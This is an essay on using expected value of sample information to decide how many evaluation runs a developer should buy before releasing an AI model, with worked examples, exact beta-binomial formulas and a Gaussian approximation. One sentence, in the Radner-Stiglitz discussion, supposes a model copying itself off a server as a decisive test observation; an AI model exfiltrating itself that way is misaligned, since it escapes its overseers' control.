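# Sizing pre-deployment AI evaluations by the expected value of sample information

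## The release decision and what a test is worth

The expected value of sample information (EVSI), a quantity from Bayesian decision theory, is the amount by which a planned set of observations should, on average, improve a decision. Health economists use it to judge whether a new drug needs another trial and how many patients to enrol. An AI developer faces the same kind of problem before releasing a finished model. It does not know exactly how often the model will fail in use, and more testing takes time and money.

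The unit of testing is the evaluation run, one trial of the model on one task, which the developer scores as a pass, a failure or a number. The developer must choose how many runs to buy, which might be fifty or fifty thousand. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) measures the benefit of each option in the same units as its cost, so the developer can subtract the cost from the benefit.

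The calculation requires a decision, and the simplest has two actions, release and hold back. Companies describe their process in these terms, at least in their written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy that senior leadership will review the safeguards evaluation report "as part of a go/no-go decision". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulatory frameworks also require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment. Staged release or restricted access would add actions, and the formulas below allow any number of them.

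Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise evaluators to identify the decision before designing the test. They also consider errors in both directions. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release, and one that is too strict can keep a useful model from people. Calculating EVSI requires assigning a numerical loss to each of these errors.

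### The choice without a test

Write $\theta$ for the failure rate, the share of uses in which the released model goes wrong. Suppose that each use brings a benefit $b$, that each failure causes a loss $L$, and that the model will serve $N$ uses before a successor replaces it. If holding back is worth zero, the incremental net benefit (the value of releasing minus the value of holding back) is

$$B(\theta) = N(b - L\theta).$$

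This is a straight line that falls as $\theta$ rises and reaches zero at the break-even failure rate, $\theta^* = b/L$. With a benefit of ten cents per use and a loss of four dollars per failure, the break-even rate is 2.5%. The volume $N$ does not appear in $\theta^*$, so it doesn't affect which action is better, but it greatly affects how much a test is worth.

Manufacturers faced this problem before AI developers did. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) considered a machine that makes parts, an unknown fraction of which are defective. The manager can send a batch straight to assembly or pay to screen it first. Screening breaks even when the defective fraction equals the fixed cost of screening divided by the product of the batch size and the saving from catching each defective before assembly.

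The developer does not know $\theta$, but has some idea of it from earlier models and internal use. The prior is a probability distribution describing the developer's belief about $\theta$ before the test, and the posterior describes that belief afterwards. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by giving more weight to the failure rates that made the observed results more likely.

A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about the average outcome, picks the action with the higher expected value. Because $B$ is a straight line, this choice depends only on the mean of the prior, and the developer releases if the mean failure rate is below $\theta^*$. A developer that is certain the rate is 2% therefore makes the same choice today as one that thinks it could be anything from zero to 10%, with a mean of 2%, but the two should pay very different amounts for a test. Fenwick, Steuten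 and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, state this as a general principle for health-care funders. They say that a risk-neutral decision-maker should consider uncertainty when deciding whether to gather more evidence, but that it doesn't affect the best choice now.

### Putting a value on information

The natural place to start is the ceiling. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning $\theta$ exactly before deciding. If $U(a,\theta)$ is the value of action $a$ when the failure rate is $\theta$, then

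$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[U(a,\theta)\big].$$

No real test reveals $\theta$ exactly. For a test of $n$ runs with results $X_n$, the expected value of sample information is

$$\text{EVSI}(n) = E_{X_n}\Big[\max_a E_{\theta \mid X_n}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]\Big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[U(a,\theta)\big].$$

To calculate the first term, we take each set of results the test might give, update the prior to a posterior, work out the expected value of each action, and keep the larger. We then average these values, weighting each by the probability of its results under the prior. The second term is the value of deciding now.

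The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) subtracts the cost of the test, $C(n)$:

$$\text{ENBS}(n) = \text{EVSI}(n) - C(n).$$

The best test size is the $n$ that maximizes ENBS. If ENBS is negative for every $n$ above zero, the developer should decide without testing.

EVSI is never negative, because the developer can always ignore the data. Let $a_0$ be the best action today. The best action given any set of results is worth at least as much as $a_0$ given the same results, and the value of $a_0$ averaged over all possible results equals its value today. EVSI also cannot exceed EVPI, because a developer that knows $\theta$ can choose separately for each value of $\theta$, while one with only test results must choose one action for all the values that the results leave open. EVSI never decreases as the sample grows, and it converges to EVPI, as *Expected value of sample information calculations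 for risk prediction model development* (2024) sets out for medical prediction models.

That convergence assumes that the runs provide information about everything the developer is unsure of. Runs that measure the failure rate don't reduce uncertainty about the loss per failure. *Value of Information* (2017) gives the upper limit on the value of such a test as the expected value of partial perfect information, which here is the expected gain from learning the exact failure rate and nothing else.

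EVSI is never negative, but it is an average taken before the results are in. A particular test can still mislead, since an unsafe model may pass a run of trials by luck. A more serious weakness is that the average uses the developer's own prior. A developer that is wrongly confident of its model's safety will calculate an EVSI near zero for the test that would have exposed the mistake.

The formula also gives zero whenever the same action is best after every possible result, because the two terms are then equal. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, show why by listing what can happen when a decision-maker learns the truth. If the choice stays the same, the gain is zero, however much was learned. If the choice changes, the gain is the difference in net benefit between the new action and the old one. Information therefore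 has value only if it could change a decision. Evaluations also guide repairs to the model and inform outsiders, but these are further decisions, and a developer that wants to count them has to include them in the set of actions.

### A worked example

This example uses the figures above: ten cents of benefit per use, four dollars of loss per failure, and ten million uses. The failure rate is assumed to be either 1% or 5%, and the developer assigns these rates prior probabilities of 70% and 30%. Releasing gains 10,000,000 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 600,000 dollars if the rate is 1%, and loses 10,000,000 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 1,000,000 dollars if it is 5%.

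Without a test, releasing has an expected value of 0.7 × 600,000 − 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 120,000 dollars, so the developer releases. Perfect information would let the developer avoid a bad release, which has a 30% chance of happening and would cost 1,000,000 dollars. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 dollars.

Now add one imperfect test. If the true rate is 1%, it gives a good result with probability 0.7; if the true rate is 5%, it still gives a good result with probability 0.2. (These probabilities, and the 70–30 prior, come from an example in Raiffa and Schlaifer about an unreliable tester for an electronic component.) Multiplying by the prior gives the chance of each combination:

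| Test result | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Bad | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

After a bad result, the probability of the higher failure rate rises from 30% to 0.24/0.45, or about 53%. Releasing would then lose money on average, so the developer doesn't release and gets zero. After a good result it releases, which contributes 0.49 × 600,000 − 0.06 × 1,000,000 = 234,000 dollars to the expected value. Subtracting the 120,000 dollars the developer could expect without the test leaves an EVSI of 114,000 dollars, a little over a third of EVPI.

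If the test costs 30,000 dollars, ENBS is 84,000 and the test is worth buying. If it also delays release by a tenth of the model's useful life, the developer loses a tenth of the 234,000, and ENBS drops to 60,600. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's original version, the test costs more than it is worth. Its result would determine whether to adjust the component, but testing first has an expected utility of 76, compared with 82 for adjusting the component immediately.

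A small change to the prior makes the test worthless. If the developer is instead 90% sure of the lower rate, a bad result raises the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 23%. That is a large shift in belief, but releasing still has a positive expected value. The developer would release after either result, so EVSI is zero even though EVPI is 100,000 dollars. Two independent tests of the same kind, however, have a combined EVSI of 15,400 dollars, because two bad results would make holding back the better choice. A developer therefore cannot conclude from one run's zero EVSI that a thousand runs would be worthless too, and has to calculate the EVSI of the whole batch.

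### Where the method came from, and why it was slow

Robert Schlaifer set out the general approach in a 1959 textbook, *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions*. His 1961 book with Howard Raiffa defined EVPI and EVSI in the form used here, and called ENBS the "expected net gain of sampling". Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. Much of the later work on computing EVSI comes from health economics, where the choice is between treatments and the test is a clinical trial.

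The 1961 book included charts that gave the best sample size directly for problems with two actions, linear utility and normal distributions. In other cases the formula is awkward to compute, because it takes an average, then a maximum, then another average. Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, describe the standard remedy, which nests one simulation inside another. The analyst draws $S$ values of the unknowns from the prior and simulates one set of test data from each. For every simulated data set, the analyst then draws $R$ values from the posterior and runs the decision model on each. This takes $S \times R$ model runs, with both numbers typically in the thousands. In their three medical case studies, the nested method took weeks, while newer approximations took minutes or hours and gave similar answers.

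The expected value of sample information can be calculated exactly when the release decision depends on a single failure rate and each run either passes or fails. The nested calculation becomes burdensome when net benefit comes from a larger model with many unknowns, or when the analyst wants to compare many test designs.

### What the developer has to state

None of these calculations can start until someone has put numbers to the following.

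- The benefit per use, net of running costs, compared with what users would have if the developer held the model back.
- The loss per failure. If failures differ widely in severity, an average will do only as long as total loss stays proportional to the number of failures.
- The volume and duration of deployment. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people whom the decision will affect, now and later, and warn that this number is itself uncertain and needs a sensitivity analysis. In the example above, doubling the number of uses doubles EVSI.
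- The prior for the failure rate, including how spread out it is.
- The cost per run, with computing, staff time and grading, plus any fixed cost of building the test.
- The cost of delay. Fenwick and colleagues weigh the gain from waiting for evidence against the benefits that people forgo in the meantime. For AI companies there is a competitive cost as well: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a developer that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

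The loss per failure is probably the most contentious entry, because it depends on whose losses count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI and risk security breaches. In its model, a breach that costs the firm $L$ costs society $(1+e)L$, where $eL$ is the harm to outsiders, so the socially best level of deployment is never higher than the level the firm would choose.

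A laboratory's benefits from a release can also differ from society's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of open-weight releases (those in which anyone can download the model), argues that a laboratory may restrict access more than is best for society, because restriction protects its subscription revenue but blocks defensive uses that would have helped other people. The same laboratory may release too freely when openness undercuts a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on outsiders.

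It is tempting to assume that whoever counts more harm will want more testing. The worked example shows otherwise. Here are the same prior and the same single test, with only the loss per failure changed:

| Loss per failure (dollars) | Break-even failure rate | Best action without a test | EVPI (dollars) | EVSI (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 2.50% | Release | 300,000 | 114,000 |
| 4.50 | 2.22% | Release | 375,000 | 184,500 |
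| 6.00 | 1.67% | Hold back | 280,000 | 76,000 |
| 8.00 | 1.25% | Hold back | 140,000 | 0 |

The prior mean is 2.2%. At 4.50 dollars the break-even rate is almost the same, so the choice is nearly a toss-up and the test is worth the most. At six dollars the model would be held back without the test, so the test is valuable because it can lead to a release, whereas at four dollars it is valuable because it can prevent one. At eight dollars even a good result leaves too much chance of the higher failure rate, so a public body that used this figure would hold the model back with or without the test. Good results on two independent tests would be enough to change its decision, and the pair of tests would be worth 32,600 dollars to that body.

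## Exact calculation for pass-or-fail runs

The example above allowed only two failure rates, 1% and 5%, but a developer is usually unsure over a whole range of rates. When each run either passes or fails, a beta distribution is a convenient way to describe that uncertainty. It covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its density at a failure rate $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

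Suppose the developer makes $n$ independent runs and $k$ of them fail. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, the likelihood of that record. The product has the same form as the prior, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha+k$ and $\beta+n-k$. Its mean is

$$m_k = \frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

The sum $n_0 = \alpha+\beta$ is the prior effective sample size, the number of observations that would give as much information as the prior. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, with weight $n_0$, and the failure rate in the test, with weight $n$. A developer whose prior is Beta(1, 99) expects a failure rate of 1%, about as firmly as if it had already seen one failure in 100 runs.

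Net benefit is still the straight line from the previous section, which we can write as $NL(\theta^*-\theta)$. The developer therefore needs only the posterior mean to choose an action, and it releases if $m_k$ is below $\theta^*$. There are just $n+1$ possible results, from no failures to $n$ failures, so EVSI is a finite sum:

$$\text{EVSI}(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} w_k \max\{0,\; NL(\theta^* - m_k)\} \;-\; \max\{0,\; NL(\theta^* - m)\}.$$

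Here $m$ is the prior mean and $w_k$ is the probability, judged before the test, of exactly $k$ failures. These probabilities form the beta-binomial distribution, which is more spread out than a binomial distribution because the developer doesn't know the failure rate.

### The steps

1. Choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and write down $N$, $L$ and $\theta^*$.
2. For a test of $n$ runs, find the probability of a clean record. It is the chance that the first run passes, times the chance that the second passes given that the first did, and so on:
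$$w_0 = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$
3. Get the other probabilities from it one after another:
$$w_{k+1} = w_k \cdot \frac{(n-k)(\alpha+k)}{(k+1)(\beta+n-k-1)}.$$
4. For each $k$, compute the posterior mean $m_k$ and the value of the better action, which is $NL(\theta^*-m_k)$ if that is positive and zero otherwise.
5. Multiply each value by its $w_k$, add them up, and subtract the value of deciding now.
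6. Subtract the cost of $n$ runs to get ENBS. Repeat for every $n$ that the developer could afford, and keep the largest.

A spreadsheet can do this calculation without simulation. For large $n$, adding logarithms in the second step is safer than multiplying thousands of fractions.

Simulation is useful again when the decision depends on several rates. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) considers a medical prediction model whose net benefit depends on how common the disease is and on the model's sensitivity and specificity, each with its own beta prior. The algorithm draws true values for all three, generates a future sample from them, updates each mean by the rule above and picks the strategy that now looks best. It then records that strategy's net benefit under the true values. The average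 net benefit over many repetitions, minus the expected net benefit of deciding now, is the EVSI. An AI developer could use the same algorithm if, for example, a release decision depended on separate failure rates for ordinary and hostile users.

### Two running examples

Both examples use a Beta(1, 99) prior, ten million uses and a loss of 100 dollars per failure. They differ only in the benefit per use.

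In example A the benefit is $0.50, so the break-even failure rate is 0.5%. The developer expects a rate of 1%, at which releasing would lose $5 million, so without a test it holds the model back. In example B the benefit is $5 and the break-even rate is 5%. Releasing is worth $40 million on average, so without a test the developer releases.

With $\alpha=1$, the probability of a clean record is $99/(99+n)$, and the posterior mean after one is $1/(100+n)$. For 200 runs in example A, a clean record has probability 99/299, or 33%, and lowers the expected failure rate to 1/300, or 0.33%. Releasing is then worth 1,666,667 dollars. A single failure would leave the expected rate at 2/300, or 0.67%, which is above break-even, so results with any failures add nothing to the EVSI. The EVSI is therefore 99/299 × 1,666,667, or about 551,800 dollars.

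In Example B, by contrast, the developer would deploy without further testing, and 300 runs change that decision only if at least 20 of them fail. Under its prior, the expected number of failures is three and the probability of at least 20 is 0.28%. Holding back in those cases saves 9.5 million dollars on average. Multiplying that saving by the probability gives an EVSI of about 26,900 dollars.

| Runs | A: EVSI | A: ENBS at 500 dollars a run | B: EVSI | B: ENBS at 20 dollars a run |
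|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −50,000 | 7,700 | 5,700 |
| 200 | 551,800 | 451,800 | 19,000 | 15,000 |
| 300 | 620,300 | 470,300 | 26,900 | 20,900 |
| 400 | 754,500 | 554,500 | 32,300 | 24,300 |
| 500 | 781,200 | 531,200 | 36,200 | 26,200 |
| 700 | 855,500 | 505,500 | 41,500 | 27,500 |
| 1,000 | 920,300 | 420,300 | 46,000 | 26,000 |
| Perfect information | 1,057,700 | | 59,200 | |

(All values are in dollars, to the nearest hundred.)

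At 500 dollars a run, the best test in example A has about 415 runs and an ENBS of about 555,500 dollars. The developer releases if it sees at most one failure, which has a probability of 35%. In example B, the best test at 20 dollars a run has about 700 runs, but any size from 600 to 800 runs has an ENBS within 400 dollars of the maximum. At 500 dollars a run, the developer in example B should buy no test, because EVSI is below 100 dollars per run at every test size.

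Testing is worth much more in A than in B, even though the money at risk per failure is the same, because the prior leaves more doubt about the right decision in A. It gives a 39% chance that the failure rate is below A's break-even rate, and only a 0.6% chance that it is above B's. *Bounds and properties of the expected value of sample information* (Fatti, Mehrez and Pachter, 1987) proves a similar result for a firm that must accept or reject an investment project. Moving the project's expected value away from zero, in either direction, lowers the EVSI of a test.

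The best test in A does not guarantee safety. If the developer sees one failure in 415 runs and releases, there is a 27% chance that the true failure rate is above break-even. Over all the results that lead to release, the chance is 16%. The developer accepts this because the expected gains from good releases exceed the expected losses from bad ones. *A Bayesian Decision Approach for Sample Size Determination in Phase II Trials* (Leung and Wang, 2001) discusses a more extreme case, an earlier design by Stallard that chose the size of a mid-stage drug trial to maximize expected financial gain. That design had a 0.65 probability of recommending an ineffective treatment for the next stage, but its expected gain was more than ten times that of a design with tight control of false positives. A developer that finds such an error rate unacceptable has probably set $L$ too low, or cares about something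 that the loss function leaves out.

### The minimum useful test size

The first row of the table is the odd one. In example A, 100 runs cost 50,000 dollars and are worth exactly nothing.

The best possible result of 100 runs is 100 passes, which would lower the expected failure rate to 1/200, or 0.5%. That equals the break-even rate, so the developer would gain nothing by releasing the model. With fewer runs, even a clean record leaves the expected rate above break-even, and any failures would leave it higher still. The developer therefore holds the model back whatever the results, as it would have done without testing, and EVSI is zero. The 101st run is the first that can change this decision, and it raises EVSI to about 12,300 dollars.

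In general, a clean record can change a decision to hold back only if

$$n > \frac{\alpha}{\theta^*} - n_0 = n_0\left(\frac{m}{\theta^*} - 1\right).$$

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is the minimum useful test size. It grows with the strength of the prior and with the distance between the prior mean and the break-even rate. A developer whose expected failure rate is ten times the break-even rate, with a prior equivalent to 100 runs, needs more than 900 runs before any result could lead it to release. A test of the minimum useful size is rarely worth buying, because the value of its information must also exceed its cost. At 500 dollars a run, ENBS in example A first becomes positive at 105 runs.

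A developer that releases by default has a minimum as well, but usually a tiny one. The worst possible record is $n$ failures out of $n$, and this changes the decision if

$$n > \frac{n_0(\theta^*-m)}{1-\theta^*}.$$

For example B the right-hand side is 4.2, so five runs are enough. The EVSI of five runs is only about eight cents, because all five would have to fail to stop the release. The two formulas differ so much because, when failures are rare, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. From a prior mean of 1%, one pass lowers the expected rate to 0.99% and one failure raises it to 1.98%. If the benefit in example B were 1.50 dollars, with a break-even rate of 1.5%, a single failure would stop the release, and the first run would be worth about 48,000 dollars.

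Small tests are therefore useless mainly to a cautious developer, one that won't release until the evidence is good. This is awkward because caution about a dangerous capability is a common reason for testing. If the developer holds a prior like the one in A and acts on it, fifty passes won't change its decision, even though a short run without failures may look reassuring in a report.

The value of a test grows differently if the developer must instead publish a forecast of the failure rate and pay a penalty proportional to the squared error. Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues (2023), in *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process*, give the formula for this case, which goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer, and extend it from pass-or-fail data to observations on any bounded scale of whole numbers. For a beta prior, a test of $n$ runs provides a share $n/(n+n_0)$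 of the value of perfect information, so 100 runs would provide half of that value and 300 runs three quarters. For the release decision, the corresponding shares are zero and 59% in A, and 13% and 45% in B. Every run improves the forecast because the developer can adjust it slightly as the evidence changes, whereas the choice between releasing and holding back either changes completely or stays the same.

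### Radner and Stiglitz, and when the first run is worth something

Economists know this effect from Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 paper *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Most goods have diminishing returns, so the first unit is worth the most. Radner and Stiglitz let the quantity of information rise continuously from zero and showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount has a marginal value of zero. Free information can never do harm, so unless the information is useless, its marginal value must rise somewhere. A graph of value against quantity therefore starts flat and then bends upwards, which is the nonconcavity in the title.

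Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the original theorem, which covered finite numbers of states of the world and signals, to a much wider class of problems. They found that the result depends on two kinds of condition.

One condition is that, near the starting point, small changes in the decision-maker's beliefs must not produce large changes in the best action. A decision-maker who is exactly indifferent violates this condition, because the slightest evidence determines the choice. In the release problem, this happens when the benefit is 1 dollar per use, which makes the break-even rate 1%, equal to the prior mean. One pass is then enough to justify release, and a single run is worth about 98,000 dollars. Away from the point of indifference, weak evidence doesn't change the developer's choice.

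The other condition is that the information must not arrive too fast. Chade and Schlee give an example in which the decision-maker buys a small probability of seeing a signal that reveals the truth with certainty. Even a little of this kind of information has positive marginal value. A model evaluation would resemble this example if one rare observation, such as a model copying itself off a server, could settle the release decision by itself. De Lara and Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007), separated the two kinds of condition by finding a property of the information alone that guarantees zero marginal value for every decision-maker. When the property fails, the first small amount of information has positive marginal value in at least one decision problem.

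Developers gather information in runs, and several economic models that measure information by the number of observations have avoided the problem. These models assume normally distributed beliefs and observations, and in the decisions they study the first observation is worth the most. But counting observations doesn't always avoid the problem. Chade and Schlee construct a simple decision with normal observations in which the value of information rises at an increasing rate for every sample size. They also give a more general argument that fits pass-or-fail runs closely. If a larger sample widens the range of beliefs that the decision-maker could end up with, the value of information is not concave for some decisions. In A, the break-even rate lies between 0.67%, the lowest expected failure rate that a clean record of 50 runs can produce, and 0.33%, which a clean record of 200 runs can reach.

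Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. He measures it by how far an experiment is expected to move beliefs, and lets the decision-maker choose the most useful experiment of each size. The value of information is then concave, and the first small amount is always worth something. His proof relies on mixing experiments. In example A, instead of buying 100 runs for certain, the developer could toss a coin and buy 200 runs on heads and none on tails. Both plans buy 100 runs on average, but the coin toss has an average EVSI of about 276,000 dollars, compared with zero for the certain purchase. This doesn't make the 100-run test itself any more valuable. The coin toss is only an option for a developer that can afford 200 runs, and that developer could buy them without tossing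 a coin.

In *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (2010), Peter Frazier and Warren Powell studied how to choose the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. They found that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each alternative has been measured enough. Before that point, the curve can be S-shaped, and it may be better to ignore some alternatives completely than to measure all of them a little. A developer with three candidate models and 150 runs could face the same choice. If each candidate had a prior and payoffs like those in A, 50 runs on each would be worthless, while 150 runs on one would be worth about 398,000 dollars.

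Because of the S-shape, a developer also cannot rely on asking before each run whether it is worth its price. The textbook *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) describes a rule called the knowledge gradient, which always chooses the measurement that would be most valuable if it were the last. In example A, this rule gives the first run a value of zero, so a developer that stopped when the next run was not worth its cost would never begin. Powell's notes, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, suggest instead treating repeated measurements as a batch and choosing the batch size with the highest average value per measurement. For A, that size is 178 runs, with an average value of $2,817 per run.

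### Why there can be several peaks

ENBS in example A has more than one peak. At 500 dollars a run, the highest is near 415 runs, and there are lower peaks of about 483,000 dollars at 255 runs and about 545,000 dollars near 564 runs.

The peaks occur where the developer can tolerate one more failure. Up to 300 runs, it releases only after a clean record. As the test gets longer, a clean record becomes more convincing but also less likely, and by 300 runs these effects nearly cancel. Going from 290 to 300 runs adds less than 400 dollars to EVSI. From the 301st run on, a record with one failure is also good enough for release, and the next ten runs add 22,000 dollars. Another peak follows after 500 runs, when the developer can tolerate two failures, and then one every 200 runs, each smaller than the last.

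*More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds this pattern in a general model of the value of processing information. The value curve bends upwards again at each point where the best action after some signal changes. In A, a search that starts at the minimum useful size of 101 runs and continues until ENBS begins to fall will stop at 255 runs and give up about 72,000 dollars. A search that starts from zero will stop at once, because the first 100 runs add cost and no value. The sum is so quick to compute that there is no reason to skip any $n$.

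### Stakes, run cost and the strength of the prior

EVSI is proportional to the number of uses, so the best test size $n$ depends only on the ratio of the run cost to the stakes. Multiplying the number of uses by ten has the same effect on $n$ as dividing the price of a run by ten. The next table shows the best test for example A at different prices.

| Cost per run (dollars) | Best number of runs | ENBS (dollars) |
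|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 1,600 | 889,000 |
| 500 | 415 | 555,500 |
| 980 | 370 | 368,000 |
| 990 | 229 | 365,000 |
| 2,800 | 178 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

When runs are cheap, the best test size changes smoothly with their price. A large test leads to the wrong action only if the true failure rate is close to break-even. The width of that range shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so does the average loss from a mistake within it. The gap between EVSI and EVPI therefore shrinks roughly as $1/n$, and the best $n$ grows roughly with the square root of the stakes divided by the run cost. Cutting the price from 500 dollars to 50 raises the best size by a factor of 3.9, a little more than the square root of ten. If we add the prior's 100 runs' worth of information to both sizes, the factor is 3.3.

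As the price per run rises, the best number of runs drops abruptly at certain points. When the price passes about 985 dollars, the developer should drop from 370 runs to 229, because a test long enough to tolerate a failure is no longer worth its price. Above 2,817 dollars, it should go from 178 runs to none. It should never buy 50 or 150 runs, whatever the price. According to Chade and Schlee, Radner and Stiglitz concluded from their theorem that the demand for information is a discontinuous function of its price and that nobody buys a small quantity. Low stakes have the same effect as high prices. At 500 dollars a run, a developer in A's position should buy no runs if it expects fewer than about 1.8 million uses.

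The strength of the prior matters at least as much. Here is example A again at 500 dollars a run, with a prior mean of 1% throughout:

| Prior | Effective sample size | Minimum useful test | Best number of runs | ENBS (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 50 | 51 | about 370 | 1,340,000 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 100 | 101 | 415 | 555,500 |
| Beta(2, 198) | 200 | 201 | 313 | 9,400 |
| Beta(4, 396) | 400 | 401 | 0 | 0 |

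A firmer prior makes the test less valuable in two ways. It leaves less to learn, because the model is less likely to be much better than expected, and it raises the number of runs needed to overturn the default. With the last prior in the table, the smallest test that could change the decision costs $200,500, while perfect information is worth only $185,600. As the prior gets firmer, the best number of runs rises and then falls. A developer with a vague prior needs fewer runs because the data soon outweigh the prior, and one with a very firm prior has too little to gain from a long test.

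Example B is even more sensitive. Doubling the strength of its prior, from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(2, 198), cuts the value of perfect information from 59,200 dollars to about 2,200. All of the value comes from the small probability that the failure rate is above 5%, five times what the developer expects, and a stronger prior almost removes that probability. Few developers could say whether their confidence in a new model is equivalent to 100 runs or 200. For a model that will be released by default, the difference can determine whether 300 runs at 20 dollars each are worth the money.

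## The Gaussian approximation when losses are proportional to failures

The exact sum works when the prior is a beta distribution, each run either passes or fails, and the decision depends on one failure rate. A developer might instead score each run as a number, such as the hours an agent works before its first serious mistake, or use a prior with a different shape, or calculate net benefit from twenty uncertain inputs. Health economists often face such cases, and many use a normal (Gaussian) distribution to avoid nested simulation.

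Two methods are called the Gaussian approximation. The closed-form normal method treats the developer's belief about net benefit as a normal distribution and calculates EVSI with a short formula. The rescaling method keeps the developer's actual prior and uses the normal model only to estimate how far a test is likely to move the expected failure rate. We can check both methods against the known exact values for examples A and B. This section still assumes that net benefit is linear in the failure rate, since a curved relationship causes a separate error.

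### How far a test moves the posterior mean

Before the test, the developer doesn't know what its posterior mean will be, but it can assign that mean a probability distribution, called the preposterior distribution. Because net benefit is linear, EVSI depends on the test only through this distribution. The distribution's mean is the prior mean, because the developer can't expect the test to raise or lower its estimate on average. The distribution's spread depends on the size of the test.

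Write $m$ for the prior mean, $V$ for the prior variance, and $\tau^2$ for the variance of a single run's result around the true rate, averaged over the prior. The prior effective sample size is then

$$n_0 = \frac{\tau^2}{V},$$

which for a beta prior and pass-or-fail runs is the familiar $\alpha+\beta$. After $n$ runs with an average result $\bar x$, the posterior mean is

$$(1-v)\,m + v\,\bar x, \qquad v = \frac{n}{n+n_0}.$$

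The test average $\bar x$ varies for two reasons. The true rate is uncertain, which contributes $V$, and the runs are subject to luck, which contributes $\tau^2/n$. Together they give

$$\text{Var}(\bar x) = V + \frac{\tau^2}{n} = V\left(1+\frac{n_0}{n}\right) = \frac{V}{v}.$$

The posterior mean weights $\bar x$ by $v$, so its variance is $v^2$ times that of $\bar x$, or $v^2 \cdot V/v = vV$. Its standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt v$ times the prior standard deviation.

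The weight on the test average is $v$, and the ratio of the posterior mean's standard deviation to the prior's is $\sqrt v$. They differ because the test average is more spread out than the prior. In examples A and B, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points and the average of 300 runs has one of 1.14 points. Multiplying 1.14 by the weight of 0.75 gives the posterior mean a standard deviation of 0.86 points, which is $\sqrt{0.75}$ times 0.99.

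With a beta prior and pass-or-fail runs, the factor $\sqrt v$ gives the exact standard deviation for every test size, without assuming a normal distribution. The two methods therefore have the correct mean and standard deviation in A and B, so any error must come from the shape of the distribution.

### The closed-form normal method

Suppose that net benefit has a normal prior with standard deviation $\sigma_B$, and that the test average is normal around the true value. Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that the posterior mean of net benefit is then normal too. Its standard deviation is

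$$s = \sigma_B\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+n_0}}.$$

Let $d$ be the distance of the prior mean net benefit from zero, and suppose that the developer holds back by default, so that the prior mean is $-d$. Deciding now is worth zero. After the test, the developer releases if the posterior mean $z$ is positive and gains $z$ on average, so

$$\text{EVSI} = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{z+d}{s}\right)dz.$$

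Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$, below, is its cumulative probability. Substituting $z = su-d$ turns the integral into

$$\text{EVSI} = \int_{d/s}^\infty (su-d)\,\varphi(u)\,du = s\,\varphi(d/s) - d\,\Phi(-d/s).$$

The last step uses $\int_c^\infty u\varphi(u)\,du = \varphi(c)$, which holds for any $c$. If the developer releases by default, the prior mean is $+d$ and the test's value comes from preventing losses. The formula is the same because the normal distribution is symmetric.

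The ratio $d/s$ is how many standard deviations the posterior mean has to move to change the choice. When the two actions are tied, $d$ is zero and EVSI is about $0.4s$. In example A with 300 runs, $\sigma_B$ is 9.90 million dollars, $s$ is 8.57 million and $d$ is 5 million. The ratio is 0.58, and the formula gives an EVSI of $8.574 \times 0.3366 - 5 \times 0.2799$, or about 1.49 million dollars.

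The integral is called the unit normal loss integral. In *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) extend it to three actions, which would cover a developer choosing between full release, restricted access and holding back. They think no closed form exists for an arbitrary number of actions. They also warn that the results can mislead if net benefit isn't normally distributed.

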